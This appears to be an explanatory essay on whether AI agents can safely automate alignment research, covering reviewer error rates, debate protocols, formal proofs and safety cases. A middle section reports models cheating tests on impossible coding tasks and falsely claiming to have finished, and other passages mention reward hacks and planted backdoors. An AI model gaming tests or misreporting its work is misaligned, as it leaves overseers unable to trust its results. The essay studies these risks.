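Some evidence from other sciences suggests that AI does this less well than people. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compares research ideas from AI agents with follow-on papers by people. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords that marked the frontier of each field a year later, while the human papers covered 36.5%. One system, AI Scientist v2, came closer, with 32.8% against 36.0% for the human papers. The comparison may favor people, because they could have read work that appeared after the agents' cutoff. It also measures how well ideas anticipate a field's direction, which isn't always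 the best one.

### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

Human alignment research also contains errors that nobody has noticed, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find. This is partly because training on human feedback rewards research that looks right to people, and so removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

Agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, and reviewers may not think to check for them. For example, an agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py" and so reveal its purpose to the model being tested. Agents produce research quickly, which leaves reviewers less time for each paper. Future alignment methods may also depend on arguments that people can't follow. If agents begin to design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect every later study that uses it.

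These are mostly predictions. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, though models seem to behave worse on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring how many errors get past reviewers by having one agent hide errors in a collection of papers while a team with AI help tries to find them.

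### Is checking easier than producing?

Jan Leike's plan for automated alignment research assumes people can judge research more easily than produce it. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he supports this with figures from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Even with so little time spent on review, separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

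Much of that agreement could be due to chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, because reviewers with the same bias will agree more often. Leike claims only that the figures hold for getting a paper into NeurIPS, and that they are some evidence that the same is true of alignment research.

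He also names cases where checking could be harder. Someone who controls the randomness in a training run can plant a backdoor, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss it. If reviewers suspect that code is dangerous, they can't run it to see what happens, and rewriting it might be easier than finding the flaw.

Leike also replies that human research has the same weakness. Bowkis and colleagues agree, so the dispute is about how much worse the AI's undetected errors would be. If they are only slightly worse, the extra speed could easily be worth it. But if reviewers miss far more errors in AI research than in human research, the larger body of research could make a company less safe even as it becomes more confident.

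### Automating the easier research first

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), divides research by how people check it:

- In "number-go-up" research, they ask whether a metric improved.
- In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether it makes new predictions and whether the math is correct.
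- In conceptual research, neither experiments nor proofs can settle the question, so people have to rely on thinking about it.

People have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one in conceptual fields such as philosophy. Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science and would automate that part first. The resulting agents could then run a huge number of experiments on how to check the rest, such as testing whether models that do well on tasks people can check also do well on tasks that are harder to check. People could supervise the agents throughout.

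This plan would help most if the empirical part is useful by itself. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it is, because someone must still judge what even a sound experiment implies for a more capable model. If they are right, automating experiments would provide more evidence for that judgment but wouldn't replace it. It could still make the judgment easier, particularly if some experiments test assumptions that many other studies share.

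Carlsmith is also reassured that other fields have trouble evaluating AI research, because this gives companies a commercial reason to solve the problem. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that companies can ultimately judge capabilities progress by revenue and try again after a failure, whereas alignment has no such measure and a failure might be permanent.

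Leike, now at Anthropic, conceded in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. He doubts this will block automation. Researchers have found ways to score several alignment problems, and decisions that require research taste take up a small fraction of the team's time. Agents could make up for weak taste by replicating their most interesting results many times. Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 have also passed the team's interview on brainstorming research ideas.

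The interview is weak evidence because it tests whether ideas sound good to researchers rather than whether they work. Replication can expose chance results, but agents built on one model can repeat the same mistake every time. A decision made in an afternoon can also determine what a team does for a year. It is easier to accept Leike's more modest claim that automating all the engineering would help a great deal even if people kept making these decisions.

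### Extending supervision to fuzzy tasks

A general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would be a more direct answer, and Leike wrote in April 2026 that this is why Anthropic had its agents work on that problem. But it is hard to know whether such a solution has worked. Suppose people want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They can't reliably grade such experiments, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if those tests measure honesty poorly, the agent may learn only to predict their results.

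Another approach is debate, in which two AIs argue about an answer and break it into smaller claims until a person can judge one of them. Bowkis and colleagues say that some of these smaller claims will still be fuzzy, and that existing protocols have no good way to recombine claims whose errors are correlated.

In October, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, presented a protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. Suppose a claim counts as true if most papers on a subject support it:

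1. One AI, Alice, says that two-thirds of the papers do.
2. If the claim is false, at most half of them really do, so at least a sixth of all the papers are wrongly on her list.
3. Her opponent, Bob, picks a paper from the list at random. The chance that it is one of the wrong ones is at least (1/6) / (2/3), or 1 in 4.
4. After ten such picks, the chance of catching at least one is about 94%.

If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, an error in just one of the 50 could overturn her argument, and Bob would have to check them all. The protocol lets Bob win by showing that her argument is sensitive to a single error.

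Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. Splitting a claim into 99 parts, then splitting each part the same way twice more, gives 970,299 small claims. If each step is as robust as Alice's two-thirds majority, the number of debates needed grows with 4³, or 64, rather than with 970,299.

The protocol makes scattered errors much less dangerous, but it doesn't solve the problem of the ten papers. The proof assumes the human verdict on each small claim is correct. If every paper contains a mistake that people can't see, Bob can pick any paper and the judge will approve it.

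### AI choosing research questions

By December 2026, there were few documented cases of AI doing alignment research that no score can judge. The clearest are the ten open-ended interpretability projects that Bai and colleagues examined. People set the broad goals and used the results mainly to test an agent that checks research.

Outside alignment, a coding agent has gone further, choosing a research question and producing a revised paper without research input from people. It did this in all five runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026). The agent looked for problems in other fields that a recent technology might help with, screened its ideas for common faults and got criticism from a different model.

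A person still had considerable influence. Fujimura set the research area in one or two sentences, and changes to those sentences during development coincided with large shifts in the questions the agent chose. External AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard of a workshop, the less selective part of an academic conference. These ratings show that the agent could produce a plausible paper, but not that anyone needed an answer to its question.

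*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examines a task closer to alignment, creating new benchmarks, and finds that it still depends heavily on people, especially for ideas. Agents also did poorly on the paper's own benchmark, HackBench, which tests whether they can locate reward hacks. Agents that can't find the loopholes in a benchmark can't yet design one reliably, and Wen and colleagues concluded in April that designing evaluations was becoming the bottleneck in alignment research.

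### New concepts and threat models

There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI proposing a concept or threat model that alignment researchers then adopted. People invented the idea of weak-to-strong generalization and the measure called performance gap recovered. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to come up with ideas and measures like these at a later stage.

Two earlier cases come close. Anthropic's auditing agent brought out the "spiritual bliss" state in Claude Opus 4, but people named and interpreted it. The agents at Arcadia Impact designed their own measure of success when they devised harder tests for their backdoors, but people had given them the problem. So far, that result has mainly been used to study how such agents behave.

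### Proofs in alignment theory

Alignment theory should be easier to automate, because a computer can check a proof. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) translated a theorem about debate into Lean, a language in which software verifies every step of a proof. Irving called the theorem fairly simple and formalized it partly so that the basic definitions would be ready for later results.

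AI systems already do new mathematical research, so they could probably help here, but published examples are hard to find. The October debate paper contains the kind of result an AI might have proved, but its acknowledgments don't credit any AI system. The paper also leaves open the well-defined question of whether a protocol can do better by using more than a person's yes-or-no verdicts.

A computer-checked proof establishes that a formal statement is true, but people still have to check that the statement says what they intended. *Lean Atlas* (2026) calls an AI-written formalization a "semantic hallucination" if it passes the checker but doesn't match the original meaning. For instance, an AI might prove that the honest debater always wins, using a definition of the judge that rules out human error. The theorem would be correct but of little use for real debates. To make such problems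 easier to find, *Lean Atlas* identifies the definitions that can change a theorem's meaning and leaves out those that matter only to its proof.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines what someone making such a case would have to show, including that the model isn't passing up substantial reward in training and that no debater can win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find.

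No published safety case for a major model appears to be mainly the work of an AI. In the nearest example, Mythos 5 reviewed the draft alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1. People wrote the assessment, and Anthropic set the question for the review and responded to the omissions that Mythos 5 pointed out.
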